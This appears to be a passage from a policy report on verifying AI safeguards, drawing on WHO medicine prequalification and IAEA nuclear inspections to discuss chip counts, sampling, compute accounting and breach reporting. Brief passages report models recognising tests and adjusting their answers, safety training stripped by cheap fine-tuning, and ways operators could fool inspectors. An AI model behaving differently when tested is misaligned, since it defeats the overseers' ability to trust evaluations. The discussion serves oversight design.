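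WHO raised its charges in 2017. Since then, a full assessment of a finished medicine has cost about $25,000, and keeping it on the list has cost up to about $20,000 a year. Donors pay much of the programme's remaining cost. By the early 2020s the list contained more than 600 finished medicines. WHO does not let manufacturers use its name or emblem to advertise them.

No law obliges a manufacturer to apply, but buyers make it hard to avoid. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which spends well over a billion dollars a year on health products, generally pays for medicines for these diseases only if WHO has prequalified them or a strict national regulator has approved them. A panel of experts can allow temporary exceptions. A maker of malaria tablets with neither approval can still sell to private pharmacies, but it loses much of the donor-funded market, which is worth far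 more than the $20,000 annual fee.

The order of the steps matters for AI. Before any manufacturer applies, WHO decides what it will assess and what evidence it needs, so an applicant can't choose an easier assessment. The manufacturer also knows from the start that WHO will publish a summary. In the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, each evaluator has had to negotiate these points with the company it was about to examine.

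The drug trade's stable products and powerful buyers would be hard to replicate in AI. A tablet keeps the same recipe for years, and WHO can buy one in a shop and test it, whereas a developer may change a model several times in the months an assessment takes. A safeguards body would therefore have to check training records or working practices as well as individual models. The largest AI developers also sell to millions of customers, none of whom has as much power over them as the Global Fund has over drug makers. Governments that bought AI services jointly might have that power, and so might chip suppliers, who could ask a developer for proof of safeguards before filling a large order.

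### Four ways to weaken an invited check

A company that invites inspectors helps set the terms of the inspection, and can push for terms that make the result look better than the facts justify. It can do this in at least four ways, each of which leaves a sign that outsiders can look for.

The easiest way for a company to skew an inspection it requests is to choose a flattering scope. In a published report, the sign of this is a gap close to the subject that caused concern. The inquiry at OpenAI covered events up to 13 July, although agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date. OpenAI had a reason for the cut-off, since the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and Wijk and colleagues tell readers what the dates exclude. Without that disclosure, the gap would have been harder to notice. The contract should therefore start from a standard list of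 questions for each type of request, as WHO's does. The company should be able to add questions but not remove them, and the inspectors should publicly list anything they asked to examine but could not. METR's proposal for embedded assessments already provides a standard in a small way, because anyone can compare it with what OpenAI agreed to.

A company can also block publication. The clearest sign is that a year after the company announced an inspection in a press release, no report has appeared. Unexplained redactions are another sign. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an evaluator who works for several of them could carry secrets from one to another, so a right to publish everything would keep many companies from applying. The contract could set the publication date and give the company 30 days to mark secrets for removal, which could include evidence but not conclusions. An arbitrator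 would settle disputes about what counts as a secret.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI offer a useful model. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from staff that it can't establish in another way, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can report the refusal. A safeguards contract could use the same rule, so that a company's refusal to make a statement can always be reported.

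Payment is harder to deal with, because somebody has to pay the evaluator. The signs of a problem are a direct contract between the company and its evaluator, other business between them, and a fee that depends on the result. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should in the long run come from "pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that they already had a partnership, announced in December 2025, under which they run a joint business group. In September more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture seems to fail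 that test, whatever the quality of its staff.

METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the August inquiry, which it valued at about $400,000. It used the credits for analysis that three people could not have done by hand, and disclosed them in the report. Refusing fees doesn't settle whether METR is independent, because critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

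Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry body or a public agency should choose and pay the auditors. A safeguards contract could work the same way. The company would pay the body in advance, and the body would assign its own staff or an accredited auditor, who would have to disclose past work for the company and wait a year before taking a job there. Having more clients would also make the body less dependent on each one. If one of ten equal clients left in anger, the body would lose a tenth of its fees, compared with half if it had only two. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make a small evaluator depend on a single company.

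Finally, a company can move work to a subsidiary or contractor that the agreement doesn't cover. WHO faced a similar problem in 2004, when it removed several generic HIV medicines from its list after inspectors found faults at outside laboratories that had run studies for the manufacturers. Inspecting only the factories would have missed these faults.

For AI, a company's accounts often provide the best outside sign of activity beyond what its agreement covers. Suppose a group's audited accounts show that it owns AI servers worth $1.5 billion, while its agreement covers only site Y, where the chips are worth $600 million. At least $900 million of hardware, or 60 per cent, is somewhere else. The company may not be using it for anything it promised to avoid, but readers of the finding should know about it. Accounts are less useful for rented computing, which is included in running costs, often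 together with other services. A sudden transfer of engineers to a new affiliate would be another warning sign.

The parent company should sign the contract for itself, for every company it controls and for any contractor that does the covered work, including firms that rent computing power to it. It should give notice before moving such work and name every site that takes it on. Covering a subsidiary abroad also requires the consent of the state that hosts it. If that state refuses, the parent should either keep the covered work out of the country or accept a finding that lists the subsidiary as unchecked.

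## Checking what has been declared

Once a safeguards agreement is in force, checking follows a set order. The party under safeguards declares what it has and does, inspectors visit to confirm the starting position, and routine checks continue for as long as the agreement lasts. If something doesn't match, the inspectors look for an explanation. The safeguards body draws a conclusion at regular intervals. The IAEA follows this order for nuclear material, on a roughly yearly cycle, and an AI body could do the same with different instruments.

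Suppose an operator has a site with 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that engineers often use as a yardstick. The operator has promised that nobody will use the site for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides an AI declaration into ownership and use. The operator states which chips it owns and where they are, then what they have been used for, including the models, data and code involved. Ownership is less sensitive because a rival gains little from knowing how many chips a building contains, but could use a stolen model immediately.

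For ownership, one model is the IAEA's physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all nuclear material at a facility. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. Her version of the inventory would list chips, other processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low because it would need a central body with the power to make developers report. Safeguards on request avoid most of this difficulty because the operator has already agreed to report.

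Nuclear operators also keep a running balance of what they hold, and a chip operator could do the same. If the site started the year with 96,000 chips, received 6,000 and sent back 2,000 faulty ones, inspectors should find 100,000. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted one by one, so each missing chip should have an explanation. A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid loses a little in pipes and filters, and every measurement has some error, so a small gap between the records and the stock is normal.

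The declaration of use can be fairly short if the promise concerns only the size of training runs. A list of jobs, with the chips used, start and end times and number of operations for each, would be enough to begin with. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, points out that self-reporting doesn't replace external verification. But a detailed declaration commits the operator to claims that inspectors can test. An operator who lies has to keep the lie consistent with delivery notes, electricity bills and what the staff remember.

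### The baseline visit

Inspectors start with the building. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their design drawings, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In a data centre, inspectors would look for undeclared halls, and for power lines, cooling or network cables too large for the declared equipment.

The inspectors would then count everything once. H100 chips usually come eight to a server, so the site has 12,500 servers. If each server takes two minutes, ten inspectors working eight-hour days would finish in just over five days. They would record the identity of each chip, compare it with the supplier's shipping records, and install cameras to show whether any equipment leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers such inspections possible immediately if inspectors have physical access.

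A serial number on a case doesn't prove that the chip is inside. Inspectors can have a sample of chips run a short calculation and time it, which would expose an empty case or a slower chip. A chip can also prove its identity by signing messages with a secret digital key stored on it. But anyone who extracts the key can make another machine impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

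### How many chips to check

Nobody will want to repeat a full count every month, so on routine visits inspectors check a random sample. Suppose the operator has secretly removed r of the site's N chips, and the inspectors pick n entries at random from the declared list. Each missing chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that all r escape is approximately (1 − n/N)^r. The body decides what chance of missing the shortfall it can accept, calls it β, and solves for n:

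n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

The IAEA uses a similar formula to plan its checks on nuclear items. This formula also needs a value for r, the shortfall that matters. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb.

For the AI site, the equivalent is the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run in a reasonable time, say 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 can perform 989 × 10¹² operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, or about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ at 40 per cent use. The run would therefore need about 32,500 H100s.

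With β at 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of noticing the shortfall, the results for the site of 100,000 chips are:

| Missing chips | Checks needed | Time those chips would take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2,276 | 80 years |
| 1,000 | about 230 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | about 23 | 293 days |
| 32,500 | about 7 | 90 days |

If the body cared only about a diversion large enough for a forbidden run within 90 days, it would need to check just seven chips. If a third of the chips were gone, checking seven at random would very likely reveal at least one missing.

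There are good reasons to check more chips. The operator could train for longer than 90 days. It could also use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100, so about 16,000 chips would be enough to reach the limit. The parties may also agree on a lower limit later. At five minutes a chip, 230 checks take about 19 hours of work and 2,276 take about 190. The smaller sample is sensible as a routine check for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the larger one would be worth the effort only if the parties also feared small diversions, such as chips taken for resale.

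An operator with several sites might spread the shortfall across them. If it takes 3,250 chips from each of ten sites of this size, it still collects 32,500. But inspectors who draw one random sample from the whole million chips need to check only about 71 to have the same 90 per cent chance of noticing. Spreading the shortfall therefore makes little difference, as long as all ten sites are on the list.

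The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every gap or dummy, and that the operator can't prepare for the sample. An operator who knew which 230 entries the inspectors would check could keep those chips in place and remove any others. Inspectors should draw the sample after they arrive and forbid the movement of chips until they finish. Short notice also helps, and the 24 hours in the US–Saudi nuclear text would probably be enough for a count.

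No formula can determine β, because it depends on how much doubt governments will accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections could also be used for spying. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

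If all 230 chips are in place, the inspectors have good evidence that the operator has not removed 1,000 or more. They learn nothing about other sites, because N includes only declared chips, and they do not learn what the chips computed. Working together at 40 per cent utilisation, all 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, so the operator could complete a forbidden run between two monthly visits and still pass both counts.

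### What the chips computed

To check a limit on compute, inspectors have to account for how the chips' time is used as well as where the chips are. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40 per cent use, or 28 million at full speed, which real training runs don't reach. If inspectors can confirm how the site used 188 million chip-hours (87 per cent of the total), the remaining 28 million are too few for a forbidden run. The operator could still combine those remaining hours with unverified chip time at other sites to complete one.

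Job logs show what the operator says the chips did. Inspectors can test a log by repeating part of a job. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspectors choose one interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result roughly matches the copy saved at its end. But an operator might be able to construct data or code that passes this test without having done the declared training. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

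The operator could also overstate the computing a job needed, for example by declaring 30 million chip-hours for a job that needed only 20 million, and use the difference for something else. The signs would be a job that looks unusually slow for the hardware, or electricity use that doesn't match the declared job. Inspectors need fairly precise estimates to detect this, because an error of 10 per cent on the quarter's total comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, most of what a forbidden run would need at full speed.

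### Which methods are usable now

Baker and colleagues arrange the possible methods in six layers, three that depend on people and three that depend on equipment. Any one layer could in principle be enough to verify compliance if states fully implemented it. The table adds two methods from Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection and cameras | Whether declared chips are in place | Usable now |
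| Whistleblower programmes | Anything the staff know | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the operator's account | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and uses | In use by states, but hard for others to verify |
| Limits on connections between chips | That groups of chips can't easily train together | Close to usable, with minor changes to existing equipment |
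| Power and other sensors, with partial repetition of jobs | Whether declared jobs explain the site's activity | Research |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Partly on sale, but probably not secure enough |

The layers based on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, work because large AI projects are hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting most of the people who build and maintain data centres. A forbidden run might need far fewer people, especially if AI takes over more of the engineering. A government could also choose loyal staff and watch them closely. The body may therefore learn of a violation through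 interviews and whistleblowers, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

Security features in the chips would reveal the most, since they could record the code and data directly. They also require the most trust in the manufacturer. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products. Manufacturers can seldom repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors are easier to add to existing machines and to design securely, but they observe the chips only from outside and give less precise results.

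Limits on connections particularly suit sites that only serve existing models. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group can still answer users' questions, because text needs little capacity, but it can't efficiently join thousands of others in training. An operator who says a site only serves models could accept this limit, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

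*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Judging by the names, inspections and interviews would count as oversight, repeated training segments as proof, and sensors or features built into chips as infrastructure. Oversight would then be the only approach that a body could largely use today. The team, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing.

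Progress has been slower than it could have been. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor, which sits beside an AI chip, in less than two years. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville) writes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for research, so his view is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the caution of Shih and colleagues. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo reports that leading figures from the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

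The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with serious effort, could check rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. The two views are compatible because the report's estimate depends on investment. A body that opened next year should therefore accept promises that inspectors can check by counting chips, and treat promises about computing as trials until the tools improve.

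### Why completeness is harder

A declaration's correctness is easier to establish than its completeness because the declaration tells inspectors where to look. It has a known number of entries, so inspectors can check a sample and calculate the chance of missing an error. They have no such list of undeclared data centres, which could be anywhere, and finding none at the sites they search doesn't prove that there are none elsewhere.

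Baker and colleagues divide completeness into two problems. An operator may use declared chips for an undeclared purpose, or it may have undeclared chips. Access to the declared site can help with the first problem, because the accounts of chip-hours would show unexplained time there. Inspectors can do little about undeclared chips without information from other sources or access to other sites. The party that requests safeguards names the site and usually consents to inspection only there, so safeguards on request often cover only correctness.

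A determined cheat will target the weakest part of the system. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false job log but a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret site, the cheat will build the secret site. Spending more on monitoring the declared site would then improve the reported figures but hardly change the chance of catching a violation. Before paying for better sensors, the parties should ask whether the money would be better spent tracing chips outside the site.

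Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle check samples at each stage from manufacture to destruction. Buildings are less useful to track because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. If the links between them were fast enough, seven sites with 5,000 chips each would together provide more than the 32,500 chips in the earlier calculation. A 5,000-chip site is much easier to hide than one with 100,000, particularly underground or inside an ordinary factory.

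Chips already on the black market are a problem for this method. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is roughly 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take about 18 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. One such network would therefore not supply enough chips for a quick forbidden training run, but several might.

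Public information can help check declarations without anyone's consent. The IAEA's Open Source Information System collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts that may bear on nuclear programmes, and is updated twice a day. Software tags each item and estimates its relevance, and an analyst then confirms or discards it. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because researchers could build it without a treaty or access to any site. The IAEA also has a voluntary reporting scheme, through which states share information they aren't required to provide. Krawec rates the feasibility of an AI equivalent as medium because it depends on companies' willingness to take part. A company could use such a scheme to disclose sites outside its safeguards agreement, but inspectors could not check them without further access.

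The IAEA compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and information from outside sources. A body with access to one site can do the same on a smaller scale. For example, if a company declares one data centre but advertises for staff to run a second, the body can ask specifically about the second, though the advertisement doesn't prove a breach.

### Checking secrets without seeing them

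Operators will ask how anyone can inspect a model or its training data without being able to steal it. The IAEA faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The United States and Russia had surplus plutonium from dismantled weapons and considered placing it under IAEA verification to show that it would never return to weapons. But the mass, shape and composition of weapon parts are secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make weapons, so IAEA inspectors from other countries could not see ordinary measurements of the parts. In September 1996 the two governments and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to look for a solution.

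An information barrier lets a machine measure a secret object and show inspectors only the answer to an agreed question. In a system developed for plutonium, a sealed container goes into a detector that records neutrons and gamma rays. A computer inside a shielded cabinet compares the readings with agreed limits and turns on a green or red light. The system checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons grade, and whether its mass is above an agreed minimum. To count as weapons grade, the plutonium must have a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of no more than 0.1. If anyone opens the cabinet, the power cuts out and the readings are lost.

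The host had to be sure that the cabinet didn't leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that it didn't show green for an empty container, so each had reason to distrust a cabinet built by the other. A simple design that both sides can examine reduces the problem. For AI monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that the parties develop together, with a random sample taken apart to check that nobody has added anything.

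American and Russian laboratories built prototypes, and lawyers drafted a model verification agreement. In September 2002 the three parties announced that they had completed their task, but nobody put the system into use. Neither government had committed to submitting a particular stock of plutonium. The leaders who had started the project had left office, and their successors gave it little priority. The Russian nuclear laboratory at Sarov demonstrated a working system in 2009. By the time the technology was ready, neither government wanted to request safeguards, and this was a bigger obstacle than the equipment had ever been.

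For AI, the closest equivalent of the shielded cabinet is what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides secure. The body supplies the machines and makes sure they run the agreed test. The operator controls the room and limits what information can leave it. Some chips also offer Confidential Computing, a feature meant to let two parties combine secret data and programs and see only the result. The British AI institute has tried it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. An article in Lawfare, an American law and security publication, describes cryptographic methods with the same aim. One side runs agreed code on its private data and proves that the result is genuine.

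Yes-or-no answers reveal very little of a large secret. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A million yes-or-no answers contain 125 kilobytes, less than a ten-millionth of that. Small secrets need more care, because a few dozen well-chosen questions could reveal how many examples a developer used for training. The operator should therefore approve the types of question in advance and limit their number, as the designers of the plutonium system did.

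Three things carry over less well to AI:

- **Identity.** A plutonium container stays where the inspectors seal it, but an operator can submit one copy of a model for the test and use a different version elsewhere. Inspectors would have to compare digital fingerprints, as in the tax office example.
- **Origin.** A test can show that a dataset contains no banned material, such as certain biological sequences, without showing that the developer trained the model on that dataset. Inspectors would also have to repeat part of the training.
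- **Behaviour under test.** Plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research in which advanced models recognised tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and warns that models can adjust their answers when they do.

### Can inspectors count AI as they count uranium?

Rost thinks that comparisons with the IAEA fail at this point. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and find traces of material, but he sees no equivalent for measuring what an AI model can do. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because a better question might have brought the ability out. Rost adds that nuclear inspectors don't need to match the abilities of what they inspect, whereas someone testing a highly capable model may need to. Without an answer to this,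 he argues, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution but not the measurements that make its findings credible.

Others reply that inspectors should measure the resources that go into a model, such as chips and electricity. They can do this even if the model is more capable than they are. Gomes quotes an earlier study by Sastry and colleagues, which calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and notes that very few companies produce the chips. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on the same idea in their proposal for a group of states, led by the United States and China, to cap the size of training runs.

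The reply is right about promises that concern chips and training runs, but it doesn't help much with promises about what a model can do, because the connection between compute and ability is loose and keeps changing. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed fairly little since 1945, whereas the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites. Baker and colleagues accept that a fixed limit on compute can only delay particular abilities, and they see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

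Some dangerous changes need very little compute. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An inspector who accounts for every large training run would miss one this small. Checking a developer's promise that its model will refuse to help with weapons therefore requires repeated tests of the version in use, and those tests will support only a modest finding.

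Physical differences make AI harder to check than nuclear material in some ways and easier in others. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later, but a deleted training run may leave nothing except logs. Anyone with access to a model can also copy it in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium. Chips are easier to track because they carry serial numbers, stay in solid pieces and come from a handful of factories. These differences favour safeguards on hardware and the training process over safeguards on finished models.

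### Resolving anomalies

Most anomalies will have ordinary explanations. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 900 in the same period, and some of the faulty chips would be away for repair on any given day.

Suppose inspectors check 230 chips and find one missing. The best estimate is that about 435 are missing from the whole site. If 1,700 or more were missing, the inspectors would have found at least two missing from their sample about nine times out of ten. A forbidden run would take nearly five years even with 1,700 chips, so there is no reason for alarm. The inspectors should ask for the chip's repair record, check it with the repair company, and enlarge the sample if the record doesn't exist.

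A gap in the chip-hours could be more serious. Eighty million unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run, even at 40 per cent use. Baker and colleagues list responses from least to most burdensome. The body could first ask for clarification, then investigate the gap, and then apply more intrusive checks to the jobs in question, such as repeating them on a trusted cluster. After that, it could demand a temporary pause of the machines or impose partial penalties. Under safeguards on request, the body could do only what the agreement allows, and many operators will refuse to give it the power to order a pause.

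The agreement should set a deadline for each step and require the operator to preserve all relevant records from the day of the first question. Otherwise the logs could be deleted before the correspondence ends. The agreement should also state whether refusal counts as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That inference is fair when the operator has promised the access. If inspectors ask for something beyond the agreement, the operator may have good reasons to refuse, and the body can only record that the question remains open.

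### The conclusion

A safeguards body should state how much checking supports each of its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI developers, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception. The body could use a similar scale. It would assign a low level if it had made one visit and read the logs, and a higher level if it had used sensors, repeated jobs and confidential interviews throughout the year. An operator could then ask for a limited check without getting credit for a thorough one.

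For the site of 100,000 chips, the body should report separately on the count, the computing and any search for undeclared activity. It could say that the sample would probably have revealed a shortfall of 1,000 chips, and that inspectors found none. If it had confirmed 190 million of the 216 million chip-hours, it could say that the remaining 26 million were too few for a run above the limit at that site. If it had confirmed only 100 million, it should say that it couldn't tell whether such a run had taken place, even if every log looked genuine. It should begin its report on undeclared activity by stating what access it had. "Inspectors found no undeclared sites" would be true but misleading if the agreement gave them no right to look for any.

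## Reporting a breach and ending the safeguards

Suppose inspectors at the site with 100,000 chips cannot account for 80 million chip-hours in one quarter. That is enough for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a broken logging system could also explain the gap. The safeguards agreement has to settle how the body gets from this discrepancy to a finding. A timetable might look like this:

1. **Questions.** Inspectors describe the gap in writing, and the operator has 14 days to explain it.
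2. **Extra access.** If the explanation fails, inspectors have 14 days to repeat jobs, question staff and visit any other place the agreement opens to them.
3. **Time to correct.** The operator has 14 days to restore the missing records or stop the run. Nobody can undo a finished run, so in that case the body skips this step.
4. **Formal finding.** The body's governing board has 14 days to decide whether the operator broke its promise.
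5. **Report.** The body sends the finding to the recipients named in the agreement.

Going from discovery to a report takes 56 days. At site Y, with 20,000 chips, a forbidden training run takes about 145 days at a realistic speed. If the run began just after one monthly visit and the next visit revealed it, the report would arrive on about day 86, with 59 days of training left. The larger site could finish a run in 29 days, before the next visit. For that site, the body should tell the recipients on the first day that it has an open question, without yet calling it a breach.

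### Who decides under Article XII.C

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, inspectors report non-compliance (a breach of the safeguards terms) to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states decide by simple majority, and none has a veto. If they find a breach, they must call on the state to remedy it at once. They must also report it to the UN Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members.

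The article sets no deadline for that report. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance but put off telling the Security Council. It delayed the report again at four more meetings to give Iran time to change course, according to the joint statement by four Western governments in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The four governments called the duty to report mandatory, yet the Board took 15 months to carry it out. Site Y could complete three forbidden runs in that time. An AI agreement could avoid such a delay by requiring the inspectors to issue their technical statement on a fixed date, whether or not the board has reached a decision.

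The Board also made a weaker finding in the same resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. This finding doesn't require proof of diversion. An AI body would often need a similar finding, because operators can delete the logs that would prove a breach. The finding should have a consequence, such as a pause in chip deliveries, because operators would otherwise have an incentive to delete their logs rather than show them.

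If a state doesn't correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance from the Agency or its members and call for the return of supplied materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. The Agency has no other penalties. Unlike Kirchschlaeger's proposed agency, it can't levy fines or order disconnection, and trade sanctions or military force would have to come from states.

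These penalties are weakest against a state that requested safeguards on its own activities, because it may have received nothing that the Agency could take back. A body for AI could still withdraw its endorsement, as WHO does when it removes a medicine from its list. In a chip deal, the seller has more influence than the body because the seller controls the next shipment, the spare parts and often the software. The two states should agree beforehand on what the seller may withhold after a finding of breach, and for how long.

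### Who should receive a finding?

Reporting results only to the parties that requested the safeguards would probably attract the most requests, because it exposes those parties to the least risk. This can be enough for a chip deal, because a seller who learns of a breach can stop deliveries. But if a company requests checks on itself, it alone would receive the report of its own breach, which would make the arrangement consultancy rather than safeguards. In that case, the report needs to go to at least one recipient outside the company.

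Sending the result to all members of the body lets other governments, which have paid for part of the work, act on it. However, the members may include the operator's rivals. IAEA staff must keep industrial secrets, but delegates report to their own governments, and some talk to journalists. When the IAEA's Board voted on Iran behind closed doors in September 2026, diplomats gave Reuters the vote count the same day. A party that agrees to inform all members should expect a serious finding to reach the press, possibly in a version that suits whoever leaked it.

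The Security Council is the only one of these recipients that can impose sanctions binding on every state. But it is a poor recipient for most AI findings, because the United States and China host most of the leading AI developers and each can veto action against itself or an ally. A duty to inform the Council would also deter governments that only wanted their chips counted. Article III.B.4 of the IAEA Statute contains a separate, more selective rule, under which the Agency notifies the Council of questions within the Council's competence, chiefly international peace and security. An AI body could adopt that rule without the automatic report.

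Publishing a finding makes it useful to people outside the agreement, such as customers and small states. It also exposes the operator to lawsuits and a falling share price, so some companies would never apply. But a company that wants credit for being inspected needs publicity, so the body could let it announce the inspection only if it agrees at the same time to make the result public, whatever it is. The IAEA decides on publication case by case. Its June 2025 resolution on Iran was an internal document until the Board decided, in the resolution itself, to release it with the director general's reports.

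For most requests, the parties should get the full result at once, and the public should get a short version without trade secrets 30 days later. Publication will deter some applicants, mostly those that want to keep a bad result quiet, though a few will have honest reasons for secrecy, such as having a defence customer. The parties must choose who will receive the results before the first visit, because afterwards a party with something to hide will know which choice would help it do so.

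### Ending the agreement

After an agreement ends, nuclear safeguards can continue on items already supplied, because neither a fixed term nor a notice period protects a supplier whose goods are still in use.

Under the IAEA Statute, a state that leaves the Agency is still bound by its contracts for Agency projects, but the clause doesn't mention safeguards applied on request, so those depend on their own terms. INFCIRC/66 agreements could expire while the reactor was still running, so in the early 1970s the Agency adopted a policy that new agreements should last as long as the supplied items were in use. Safeguards on plutonium made with those items were to continue until the Agency ended them.

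The same rule can keep the chips at site Y under safeguards if state B withdraws from its deal with state A. B may break this obligation too, but A can then complain of a breach. Without the rule, B would have no obligation to keep the chips under safeguards after withdrawing.

Article XII.C calls for the return of what a state received, but this remedy does not work for knowledge or for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If A supplied weights, B could hand back the disk and keep a copy. If B deleted the weights in front of an inspector, the inspector would know only that one copy was gone. B's engineers also cannot return what they have learned about training large models.

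A has to protect the model's weights before delivering them. It could keep the weights on its own machines and let B use the model over a network, so that A could end the service the day B left the agreement. B would dislike depending on A and might reasonably ask for a guarantee of supply in return. If B insists on having the weights, safeguards on its chips can still limit how many copies it runs at once at the safeguarded sites, but A should treat the transfer as permanent.

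### North Korea

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Samples that inspectors took at the plant indicated several operations and probably more plutonium. The IAEA asked to see two sites that might hold waste from the separation, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which urged cooperation but imposed no sanctions.

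The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return it was to get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, eventually, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. IAEA inspectors lived near the site and monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. About 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several weapons, stayed in sealed cans. This was close to safeguards on request, because two governments had made a deal and wanted an outside body to check it, although the Security Council had also asked the IAEA to do so.

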